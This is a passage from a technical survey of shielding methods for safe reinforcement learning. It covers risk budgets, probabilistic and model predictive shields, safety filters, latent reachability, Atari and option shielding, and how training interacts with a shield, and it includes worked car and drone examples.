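At the first step, the shield calculates the risk of B as 0.1, because the agent could choose A from then on. It permits B. The calculation gives the same result at every later step. An agent that chooses B four times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and after 20 uses the probability is 88%. Each calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but the shield never enforces this.

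The article accepts this weakness, arguing that a shield that remembers past risks tends to be too cautious and hard to compute, and that it blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. This is reasonable if the designer cares about future risk, but a designer who has promised a total risk of at most 10% needs a different shield.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without sometimes interfering needlessly. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the states, whichever it is, has an acceptable risk of 50%, but a policy that chooses it in both has a risk of 100%.

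Suppose the agent reaches the first state and chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If the shield permits the action, it has to block the fatal action in the second state, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. To get both cases right, the shield's decision would have to depend on what the agent would have done in the state it did not reach.

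Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that make an assumption about the paths not taken:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it permits both fatal actions. In their experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it permitted only what an absolute shield would.

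Heck and colleagues also build a shield that starts strict and becomes more permissive. After each run, it adds the choices that the agent tried to make, provided that the total risk stays within the limit even for the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow. These shields were much more permissive than the pessimistic one and kept its guarantee, though they can need large logs of past behaviour. Useless choices that appear early in the log can also use up the risk that later ones need. The shield must change only between runs, because they prove that updating it at every step can allow unsafe policies even when each version of the shield is safe.

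### Keeping the total within a budget

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes an older remedy, the permissive policy, which gives each state a set of permitted actions. Every policy that keeps to these sets meets the limit. In the four-step example, the designer could permit B at one step and only A at the others. The agent then couldn't save the risk for another step where it turns out to be more useful. Heck and colleagues note that finding the most permissive sets is NP-hard, so the computation can become impractical for large models.

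Another approach divides the permitted risk among the steps. If the limit is 0.05 and an episode has 100 steps, each step gets 0.0005. A permitted action at step t causes an immediate crash with probability at most ε_t, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the ε_t. But the agent may never take an action with a risk of 1%, even if it needs only one such action in the whole episode. Goodall and Belardinelli call an equal split typically too conservative. For tasks without a fixed end, they suggest shares that shrink over time:

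ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

These shares add up to ε. With ε = 0.05, the first step gets 0.03 and the hundredth only 0.000003.

The argument for adding up the shares requires that some action passes the test at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem assumes only that the backup policy's total risk is below ε at the start, which is too weak. Suppose a limit of 5% is split equally over two steps, and every possible first action causes a crash 4% of the time. No action passes the 2.5% test, so the backup policy acts, and 4% of the runs crash. In the remaining runs, the shield can permit a second action with a risk of 2.4%, which brings the total crash rate to 6.3%.

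A more flexible shield starts with the full risk budget and deducts what the agent uses. Goodall and Belardinelli deduct only the immediate risk of a crash at each step, then adjust the remainder to account for the agent's survival. If the budget is 10% and the agent survives an action with an immediate risk of 5%, the remaining budget is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this account part of the state. The agent observes both its state s and its remaining budget q. When it chooses an action, it also chooses a budget α(s′) for each possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

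Σ P(s′|s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q

α(s′) ≥ the minimum risk from s′

The first condition stops the agent from allocating more risk than it has. The second stops it from entering a state with less budget than the safest behaviour there needs. Suppose q is 0.5, and an action leads to state X with probability 0.1 and to state Y with probability 0.9. The agent can give X a budget of 1, which uses only 0.1 of the 0.5. If taking risks earns more reward in Y, the agent can give X a budget of 0 and Y a budget of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

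This supplies the information missing from Heck and colleagues' example. The agent has to divide its budget before chance determines which state it reaches. It can give one state a budget of 1 and the other 0, but it can't give both a budget of 1.

The table compares these methods on the four-step example with a limit of 0.1, for an agent that does not choose its actions at random.

| Method | When it permits B | Highest total risk |
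|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1 on each action | At every step | 34% |
| Optimistic shield | Once, at any step | 10% |
| Pessimistic shield | Only at the last step | 10% |
| Permissive policy | At one step, fixed in advance | 10% |
| Equal split, 0.025 per step | Never | 0% |
| Budget in the state | Once, at any step | 10% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy learned behind their shield respects the limit, both during and after training. If the minimum risks are exact, the best such policy also earns as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. In tests in six simulated environments, with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agent always stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard methods that limit expected cost also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every environment. On two tasks where the agent had to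 cross a lake of lava, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one, because the unshielded agent could take the short, dangerous route.

The extra choices make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli, who worked on that method, later compared it with their simpler one, giving both methods the exact probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | Simpler method: reward / safety | Budget in the state: reward / safety |
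|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 / 95.1% | −26.0 / 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 / 100% | 0.93 / 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 / 99.7% | 19.0 / 98.5% |
| Mini-Pacman | 99% | 0.995 / 99.7% | 0.966 / 99.3% |

Two of the measured safety rates fall short of the requirement, but within the margin of error. The simpler method earned more reward on every task, although in theory only the other method preserves the best possible policy. The agent has to choose a budget for every possible next state, so the number of choices grows quickly.

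*ProSh* (2025) also includes the budget in the state, but it learns the risks without a model, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned risks are. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

### Two drone demonstrations

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*) demonstrates both kinds of shield with simulated drones that deliver packages in a grid world.

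In the absolute demonstration, the agent had to avoid buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held however it actually flew. Avoiding this drone was the hardest part of the task, and the shield handled it from the start. Over five runs, the shielded agent had no collisions and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and earned a similar reward.

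In the probabilistic demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, in a direction that varied from cell to cell. The shields used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

| Shield | Learned route |
|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
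| ε = 0 | All the way around a building |

Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent. The zero-risk shield forced a long detour, which reduced reward. A small tolerance allowed the direct route but still ruled out the riskiest paths, so the agent had less to explore.

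These thresholds apply to each action, so a threshold of 0.03 does not mean that at most 3% of flights end in a crash. The designers also knew the rules of the grid worlds exactly, which a designer of a real delivery drone would not.

### Large and continuous models

The time to compute a shield grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of features it describes. In Pacman, each coin is either present or eaten, so 50 coins multiply the number of states by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

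A shield that protects Pacman from ghosts can ignore the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left them out and were able to compute the shield, although more than 100,000 states remained. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out features is safe only if they don't affect the danger, so a drone's shield can ignore the drone's destination but must account for the wind.

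A lookup table also needs a finite number of states, while speeds and positions vary continuously. The designer can divide them into cells, or use a shield built from logical formulas that can handle continuous values. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the overhead of the second option when the shield has to check every action at runtime. They trained over 250 agents on a simple navigation task and picked the five best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a formal analysis found that each would crash in some situations.

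In further tests without a shield, these agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. The shield reduced them to zero while overriding only 5% to 11% of actions. But it had a computing overhead of 31 to 40 times, because it also had to check the actions that were already safe.

Corsi and colleagues used formal verification to find the regions where the agent's neural network always acts safely, and switched the shield on only in the rest. This left about 60,000 small regions on average, and checking whether the agent was in one of them was slow, so they merged the regions into larger clusters. The approach suits an agent that has finished learning, because the verification no longer applies if training changes the network.

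### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The shields described so far require the agent's exact state, which may not be available. For example, an imprecise position sensor may only narrow a drone's location to several cells. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) instead tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations.

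Suppose the drone on the small grid has the belief support {1B, 2B}, meaning it is in row B, in column 1 or 2. Flying north is safe from both cells. Flying east is safe from 1B, but from 2B it can lead to the dangerous cell 3B. An absolute shield therefore permits only north. The drone then reaches row C, and the belief support becomes {1C, 2C, 3C}, because a gust may have pushed it one column east. North is again the only action safe from every cell in the set.

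Updating this set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The probability of each cell doesn't matter either, because an absolute guarantee must hold for every cell in the set. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) notes that the winning region does not depend on the transition probabilities. This helps in practice because engineers often know what can happen long before they have good statistics. A shield with a risk threshold, however, still needs the probabilities.

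The number of possible sets is the main obstacle. The nine open cells in rows A to C have 511 non-empty subsets, and 100 cells would have about 10³⁰. The 2020 paper therefore looks for a large winning region instead of the largest one, so its shield is safe but may block some actions unnecessarily. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields that cap the size of the belief support.

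### The Tempest tools

Few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields in practice, partly because building one takes expertise in formal methods. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) try to change this in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They had earlier helped develop Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, but its users had to run it from the command line and convert the output themselves.

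The new library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a known model within an ordinary Python training program. The user supplies the model, a safety question such as "what is the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps?", and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The shield can restrict the agent's choices to permitted actions or replace a forbidden action the agent chooses. If no action meets the threshold, the shield can permit only the least risky ones.

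The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, for instance by rounding a position to the nearest grid cell. A mistake in this function makes the shield look up the wrong risk. In MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters, Pranger and Könighofer avoid this problem by generating the model automatically from the environment.

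They tested the tools on two of these worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, where it slid with a probability of 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second, an opponent patrolled the grid. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it.

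Pranger and Könighofer say that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. A threshold above zero limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. The tools also list every state individually, which limits them to small models, although Pranger and Könighofer plan to add more compact methods. Outside MiniGridSafe, the user still has to write the model by hand.

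## Shielding by looking ahead with a backup policy

A robot with dozens of joints has too many states to list, so its shield can't use a table of permitted actions. Instead, the shield can check each proposed action as the robot runs, for the current state only. It simulates the action followed by the backup policy to test whether the backup policy could still keep the robot safe.

This requires a model, a backup policy and a safe region. The safe region is a set of states that break no constraint and in which the backup policy can keep the agent forever. (Control engineers call it a control invariant set.) At each step:

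1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates that action, then up to N steps of the backup policy.
3. If every simulated state satisfies the constraint and the rollout ends in the safe region, the agent executes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the agent executes the backup policy's action.

Osbert Bastani published the classic version, model predictive shielding, in 2021. According to Goodall, it uses a simple linear controller as its backup policy and assumes a known, deterministic environment.

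For the example car, the backup policy is full braking and the safe region is the set of states in which the car is stopped. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, chooses an action ten times a second, and has a task policy that always proposes holding its speed.

| Distance to obstacle | Distance after holding speed for 0.1 s | Distance needed to stop | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m | 11.5 m | 10 m | Hold speed |
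| 11.5 m | 10.5 m | 10 m | Hold speed |
| 10.5 m | 9.5 m | 10 m | Brake |

If the car brakes all the way from 10.5 metres, it stops half a metre short of the obstacle. Once it has slowed below 5 m/s, the shield lets it hold its speed for another step, because that uses less than the spare half metre.

A short horizon makes this shield overcautious but not unsafe, because a rollout that ends before the car has stopped fails the test. With N = 15, the shield simulates 1.5 seconds of braking, which is only enough to stop a car travelling at 7.5 m/s or less. The shield would therefore reject any action that takes the car above 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road.

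### How one safe check secures the next

The guarantee rests on an inductive proof that, at every step, the backup policy can take the agent from its current state to the safe region without a violation.

The claim is true at the start if the agent starts in the safe region. Suppose it is true at some step. If the proposed action passes the check, the agent executes it and moves to the next state of the simulated rollout, and the rest of that rollout is a safe route from there. If the action fails, the agent executes the backup policy's action and moves one step along the safe route it already had. Either way, the claim is true at the next step.

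For example, the car braked at 10.5 metres. The shield had already simulated this braking, and found that it would succeed, before it approved the previous action at 11.5 metres.

The proof requires no assumptions about the task policy, so engineers only have to verify the backup policy. Goodall points out that this is much easier if the backup policy is a simple controller. The proof does rely on three other assumptions.

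The shield relies on the model being right. On the ice described earlier, where the model is wrong, the car still starts braking 10.5 metres from the obstacle and hits it at almost 9 m/s.

The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic. If it is random, a risky action or plan can pass a single rollout by luck. The proof still works in a random environment if each approved rollout has a probability of at most ε_t of going wrong. A violation can then occur only if the most recently approved rollout goes wrong, so the total risk is at most the sum of the ε_t. In Goodall's Hopper task, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 10%, so the theory guarantees only a 90% chance of avoiding a violation. Checking that tolerance by sampling would take about 46,000 rollouts per decision for 99% confidence.

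**The agent must start somewhere safe.** If the car starts 9 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the shield can only brake to make the collision slower. The same is true if a pedestrian the model did not predict steps out 9 metres ahead.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Model predictive shielding either accepts the proposed action or replaces it completely. A predictive safety filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposal. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger published a version for linear systems in 2018. If the task policy proposes action a, the filter solves this problem at every step:

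minimise ‖u₀ − a‖² over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1)

subject to x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k), with every x_k satisfying the constraint and x_N in the safe region

Here f is the model, x₀ is the current state, and the agent executes only u₀. If the proposed action a can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves a unchanged, so u₀ = a.

In the example, the car is 10.5 metres from the obstacle and the task policy proposes to hold 10 m/s. Model predictive shielding brakes at the full 5 m/s². The predictive filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s² for one step, which is enough if the car brakes fully from then on. This gentler braking uses up the spare half metre, so even a small model error can cause a collision. A designer can prevent this by adding a margin to the constraint.

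The induction works almost as before. The filter can take the previous plan, remove the action the agent has already executed, and add one that keeps the agent in the safe region. The result is a valid plan, so the problem always has a solution if the model is right.

The filter also doesn't depend on one fixed escape manoeuvre. If the car can steer, the filter may find a way round an obstacle that is too close for braking. However, the computer has to solve an optimisation problem before every action. For complicated models, the solver may run out of time or miss a plan that exists, in which case the agent can carry on with the previous plan.

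### Recovery with a learned Gaussian process

The shield that Goodall published in February 2026 uses the same procedure as model predictive shielding, but learns its model, a Gaussian process, from data. The model predicts a bell curve for the state at each step of the backup rollout, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around each curve. The shield permits the proposed action if every ellipsoid contains only safe states and the last one fits inside the safe region.

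The backup controller is linear, so each bell curve can be calculated from the previous one with a formula, without sampling. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, each ellipsoid extends 3.7 standard deviations from its centre. If the car's predicted stopping point has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the shield requires 0.37 metres of spare road.

An ellipsoid of that size limits the chance of crossing one straight boundary at one step to 1 in 10,000. But a rollout can have 100 steps and several boundaries, so the chance of crossing a boundary at some step can exceed the tolerance in the proof. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the true distributions are close to Gaussian. Goodall tested the second assumption and found that it broadly held, although the distributions failed the test for skewness at many of the later steps in the obstacle tasks.

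Goodall compared the method with model predictive shielding and its 2024 extension, dynamic model predictive shielding. Both had the exact equations of motion and a noise-free environment. All three methods prevented every violation by the end of training. The table shows average returns on four of the ten tasks. For PPO-Lagrangian, which has no shield, it also shows the probability of staying safe in brackets.

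| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | Dynamic version | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 171.0 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 34.2 (0%) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 33.4 (0%) |

On the obstacle tasks, the Gaussian process shield's lead over the dynamic version is smaller than the margin of error. The result is still impressive, because the Gaussian process shield had to learn information that the other two shields were given. On the cart-pole task, all three shields lost most of the reward that the unshielded method earned.

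The formula is also much faster than sampling. In a test of action selection on cart-pole, looking 100 steps ahead took 116 seconds with 5,000 samples and 6.5 seconds with the formula, which is still far too slow to balance a real pole.

### Replacing the rollout with a safety value

Reachability analysis calculates in advance how close the agent will come to failure from each state if it acts as safely as possible. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when the state violates the constraint. The safety value is

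V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin along the best available route, so if it is negative, a violation is unavoidable. For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle, and V(s) is that distance minus the distance the car needs to stop. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, needs 10 metres to stop and is 9 metres from the obstacle, V(s) is −1 metre.

The formula also gives a backup policy, which chooses the action that leads to the highest V. The shield needs no rollouts while the agent runs, only the value of V. A common rule lets the task policy act while V(s) is positive and otherwise switches to the backup policy. For the car, this rule switches one step too late. At 10.5 metres V is 0.5, so the car holds its speed for another step and V falls to −0.5. The shield should check the value of the next state, or switch while V is still larger than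 the most it can fall in one step.

The traditional way to compute V is on a grid, which becomes far too large when there are many state variables. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V. To make the learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The discount factor γ has to be close to 1, because this version mixes the present margin into the value. For the doomed car at 9 metres, with ten steps a second, the formula gives about −0.3 when γ is 0.99, which correctly marks the car as unsafe. When γ is 0.95, it gives about +1.9, so the shield would wrongly classify the car as safe.

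#### Latent safety filters

Some failures are easy to see but hard to describe with a formula. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill whatever it does next.

Their latent safety filter gets the margin ℓ for each latent state from a classifier trained on images labeled safe or unsafe. It learns V and a backup policy from rollouts in a learned world model.

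They first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. The car drove at 1 m/s and had a minimum turning radius of 0.8 metres. If it headed straight for the centre of the obstacle, it had to start turning at least half a metre before the edge. The filter learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. Each rollout inside the world model started from a real observation and lasted at most 25 steps, to keep it from drifting too far from the data.

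This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues could check the learned values. The filter that was given only images and the car's heading was almost as accurate as one that was given the car's exact position. They report an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms.

They also tested the filter on manipulation tasks. In a simulation where a robot arm was allowed to push and tilt objects but not topple them, the filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the task policy alone. On a real arm, a person could move an open bag of sweets freely by remote control while the filter corrected movements that would have spilled them. The filter also worked with bags and backgrounds of different colours.

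The filter has no final check against a known safe region, so an error in V directly affects its decisions. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The uncertainty-aware filter that played Jenga, described earlier, is an attempt to address this weakness.

### Looking ahead without a verified backup

All the methods described so far need a backup policy with a known safe region, or a value function that plays the same role. Research on Atari games has tried to do without either.

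*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) gives 43 safety rules for Atari games. Every agent tested broke 24 of them. One of these rules was not to let a gun overheat, which an agent can always obey by not firing. The paper's shield uses the game emulator as an exact model to check whether the proposed action begins any sequence of actions that stays safe for H steps. If it doesn't, the shield chooses the agent's next most preferred action that does.

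With n actions and a horizon of H steps, there are up to n^H action sequences. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so a horizon of 5 can give about 1.9 million sequences. The shield checks the agent's own plan first and searches for alternatives only if that plan fails, so it usually avoids this search.

A horizon of 5 was enough to stop all violations of the rules that depend only on the last few frames. But DQN, a standard agent, still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every test run, with or without the shield. One rule in the bowling game is that the agent must not miss all the pins, and the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss itself. When no safe sequence remains, this shield gives control back to the original policy.

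He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the emulator with a learned latent model and called the method latent shielding. Their shield samples 10 or 20 trajectories in which the task policy continues after the proposed action. If too many are unsafe, it tries other actions, and if none looks safe it picks one at random. The shield looked only 2 steps ahead in one environment and 6 in the other. (Later papers give its horizon as 15, which is the length of the rollouts that trained the policy.)

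In a grid world with a fixed layout, latent shielding reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode. Exhaustive search with the real simulator reduced them to zero. With randomly generated layouts, latent shielding reduced violations from 33.7 to 4.5 per test episode, but it reduced violations during training by only 8%, from 15,309 to 14,018.

The learned model did relatively better in a driving task where the controls stuck half the time. Latent shielding had 0.18 violations per test episode, and exhaustive search, which examined 1,024 trajectories at every step, had 0.22. The difference is well within the margin of error.

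### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended latent shielding to look further ahead. Their method uses the DreamerV3 world model and trains two policies inside it. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy ignores reward and minimises the cost of violations. Before each action, the shield does the following:

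1. Simulate the proposed action, then let the task policy choose the later actions, for H steps in total.
2. Repeat this until there are m simulated trajectories, or traces.
3. Calculate the share of traces that are safe.
4. Execute the proposed action if this share lies between 1 − Δ + ε and 1. Otherwise, execute an action from the backup policy.

Δ is the highest probability of a violation that the designer will tolerate, and ε allows for error in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli set m to 512, H to 15, Δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.09. The share of safe traces therefore had to be at least 99%, so six unsafe traces out of 512 were enough to trigger the backup policy.

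If the estimate is within 0.09 of the truth, an action that passes has at least a 90% chance of staying safe. The designer could instead accept any share above 1 − Δ − ε, here 81%. The shield would then never block an action that meets the 90% requirement, but it might permit one with only a 72% chance of staying safe. Goodall and Belardinelli had already described this choice, and also preferred the stricter rule, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023). The estimate's error depends on the number of traces and the accuracy of the model.

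#### Safety critics

Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the limits of a short horizon with a robot next to a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. A robot that looks two squares ahead sees no acid and steps onto the belt, which carries it into the vat.

Longer rollouts would reveal the acid but accumulate more model error. The method instead trains safety critics, neural networks that estimate the future cost of violations from a given state if the task policy stays in control. The critics assign a high cost to the belt squares because earlier simulated robots ended up in the acid. The shield adds the critics' estimate at the end of each 15-step trace, which extends the shield's horizon T to 30 steps.

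A violation at step t adds γ^(t−1)C to a trace's total cost, so any trace with a violation within T steps has a total cost of at least γ^(T−1)C. The shield counts a trace as safe if its total cost is below this amount. The method trains two critics and uses the lower of their cost estimates, because overestimates would make the shield too cautious.

The test works well if the future is certain, but the critic predicts an average over possible futures. Suppose γ is 0.99, so the threshold is about 0.75C. If a trace ends in a state with a 50% chance of an immediate violation, the critic's estimate is at most 0.5C, and the shield counts the trace as safe. If all 512 traces ended in such states, the shield would estimate a 100% chance of staying safe.

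#### What follows from simulating the task policy

Model predictive shielding simulates the backup policy, but this method simulates the task policy, so the induction no longer works. A passing check shows that the task policy will probably stay safe for T steps, but not that the backup policy could rescue the agent afterwards. If the check fails, control passes to a backup policy that has not been tested from that state. Goodall and Belardinelli say the agent then stays safe provided the backup policy has finished learning.

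The horizon also affects how early the shield intervenes. Suppose the car's task policy always holds its speed. At 10 m/s, a shield with a horizon of 5 steps, or half a second, intervenes only when the obstacle is 5 metres away, which is far too late. With 30 steps, it intervenes whenever the car would reach the obstacle within 3 seconds. At 9 metres from the obstacle, it therefore permits only 3 m/s, although the car could stop safely from 9.5 m/s.

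The shield would interfere much less with a task policy that brakes in time by itself, because that policy's own simulated traces would be safe. The shield's strictness therefore depends on how careful the task policy is. This suits an agent that learns to act safely, but the critics have to stay accurate as the policy changes.

This approach doesn't require anyone to supply a backup policy or a safe region, which is a great advantage because nobody could write down either one for most Atari games.

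#### Results

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. They compared their method with plain DreamerV3 and a version with a Lagrangian penalty. The table shows total violations during training and, for two of the methods, the best score.

| Game | Violations: DreamerV3 | Violations: Lagrangian | Violations: shielded | Best score: DreamerV3 | Best score: shielded |
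|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield cut violations by 97% in KungFuMaster, where the agent must not lose energy or lives, but by only 21% in the racing game Enduro. Two agents without a world model had fewer violations in Enduro than the shielded one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

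Thousands of violations remained in every game. The model, the critics and the backup policy start untrained, so the shield offers little protection early on. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from recorded data instead.

The higher scores probably reflect the choice of games, since avoiding damage usually helps a player score. When reward and safety conflict, the two policies can work against each other. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), Goodall and Belardinelli describe a robot whose shortest route to a goal crosses a hazard. The task policy keeps driving towards the hazard and the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot never takes the safe route. They addressed this by penalising the task policy for unsafe behaviour.

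### Option shielding

A shield can also look ahead by judging a whole option at once. An option is a behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, November 2026) presents a shield that estimates the probability of completing an option safely. The shield uses neither simulated rollouts nor a backup policy.

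The method starts with a logic program that gives the probability that a single action is safe. For example, an action is unsafe if it moves the car into a cell with a pedestrian. If the steps are independent, the probability that an option is safe is the product of its steps' probabilities. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe. A critic learns from experience the average of this product over the ways the option can unfold.

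The shield then multiplies the task policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. This makes unsafe options less likely but doesn't block them. Suppose the task policy chooses a 10%-safe option with probability 0.99 and a 90%-safe option with probability 0.01. After the adjustment, it still chooses the 10%-safe option 92% of the time.

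Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had four options, one for driving to the next intersection in each direction. On a large map, the safe route took a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. On a smaller map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time, which made late braking dangerous. The table shows how much the method reduced violations over ten runs of 500,000 steps each.

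| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options with a Lagrangian limit | Near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Small | Options with a Lagrangian limit | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small | Shield that checks one action at a time | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The agents with the look-ahead shield also learned near-optimal routes on both maps, while those with the shield that checks one action at a time never learned to reach the goal on the large map. Training the critic beforehand takes extra driving, during which the agent can also break rules, so the last column is the fairer measure of safety while learning.

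The tests used correct rules and perfect sensors, and the designers chose the options by hand. Their choice matters because the critic's score covers only what happens before an option ends. An option that takes the car safely to an intersection gets the best possible score even if every road out of that intersection is dangerous.

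## Training a policy behind a shield

A shield affects what the policy learns as well as what the agent does. When the shield overrides an action during training, the reward comes from an action the policy didn't choose. The designer has to decide how the shield should change an unsafe action and which action the learning algorithm should credit with the result.

### Masking, replacement and projection

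*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they change the action. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action, either the backup policy's or one picked at random. Projection moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action.

Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 10.5 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. Holding its speed is unsafe, but braking at half or full strength is safe. The table shows how often the car takes each action if the policy ranks holding speed highest.

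| | Hold speed | Half braking | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Masking | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement, random safe action | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement, backup policy | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Masking preserves the policy's preferences among the safe actions, which here favour half braking three to one. Random replacement makes the agent try every safe action more often, which helps exploration. Projection favours actions at the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few projections in a row can leave the agent with hardly any safe actions. The same happens to the car. Half braking uses up its spare half metre, so only almost full braking is safe at the next step.

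Masking has to identify many of the safe actions, which is easy when the agent chooses from a short list. Masking therefore suits DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and the discrete version of PPO. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole range to fit the safe one. If a car can steer from −30 to 30 degrees and only −10 to 10 is safe, a choice of 15 becomes 5. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the safe range is −5 to 25 degrees, the mask allows only −5 to 5, and the car can't use the safe angles between 5 and 25.

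Replacement works with any of these algorithms and needs only one safe action. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits algorithms for continuous control, such as SAC and TD3. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has something like a predictive safety filter.

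### What to store after an intervention

After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value, Q(s, a), part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the car's current state, the estimate is 8 for holding speed and 4 for full braking. The policy proposes holding speed, but the shield applies full braking instead. The reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 5, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

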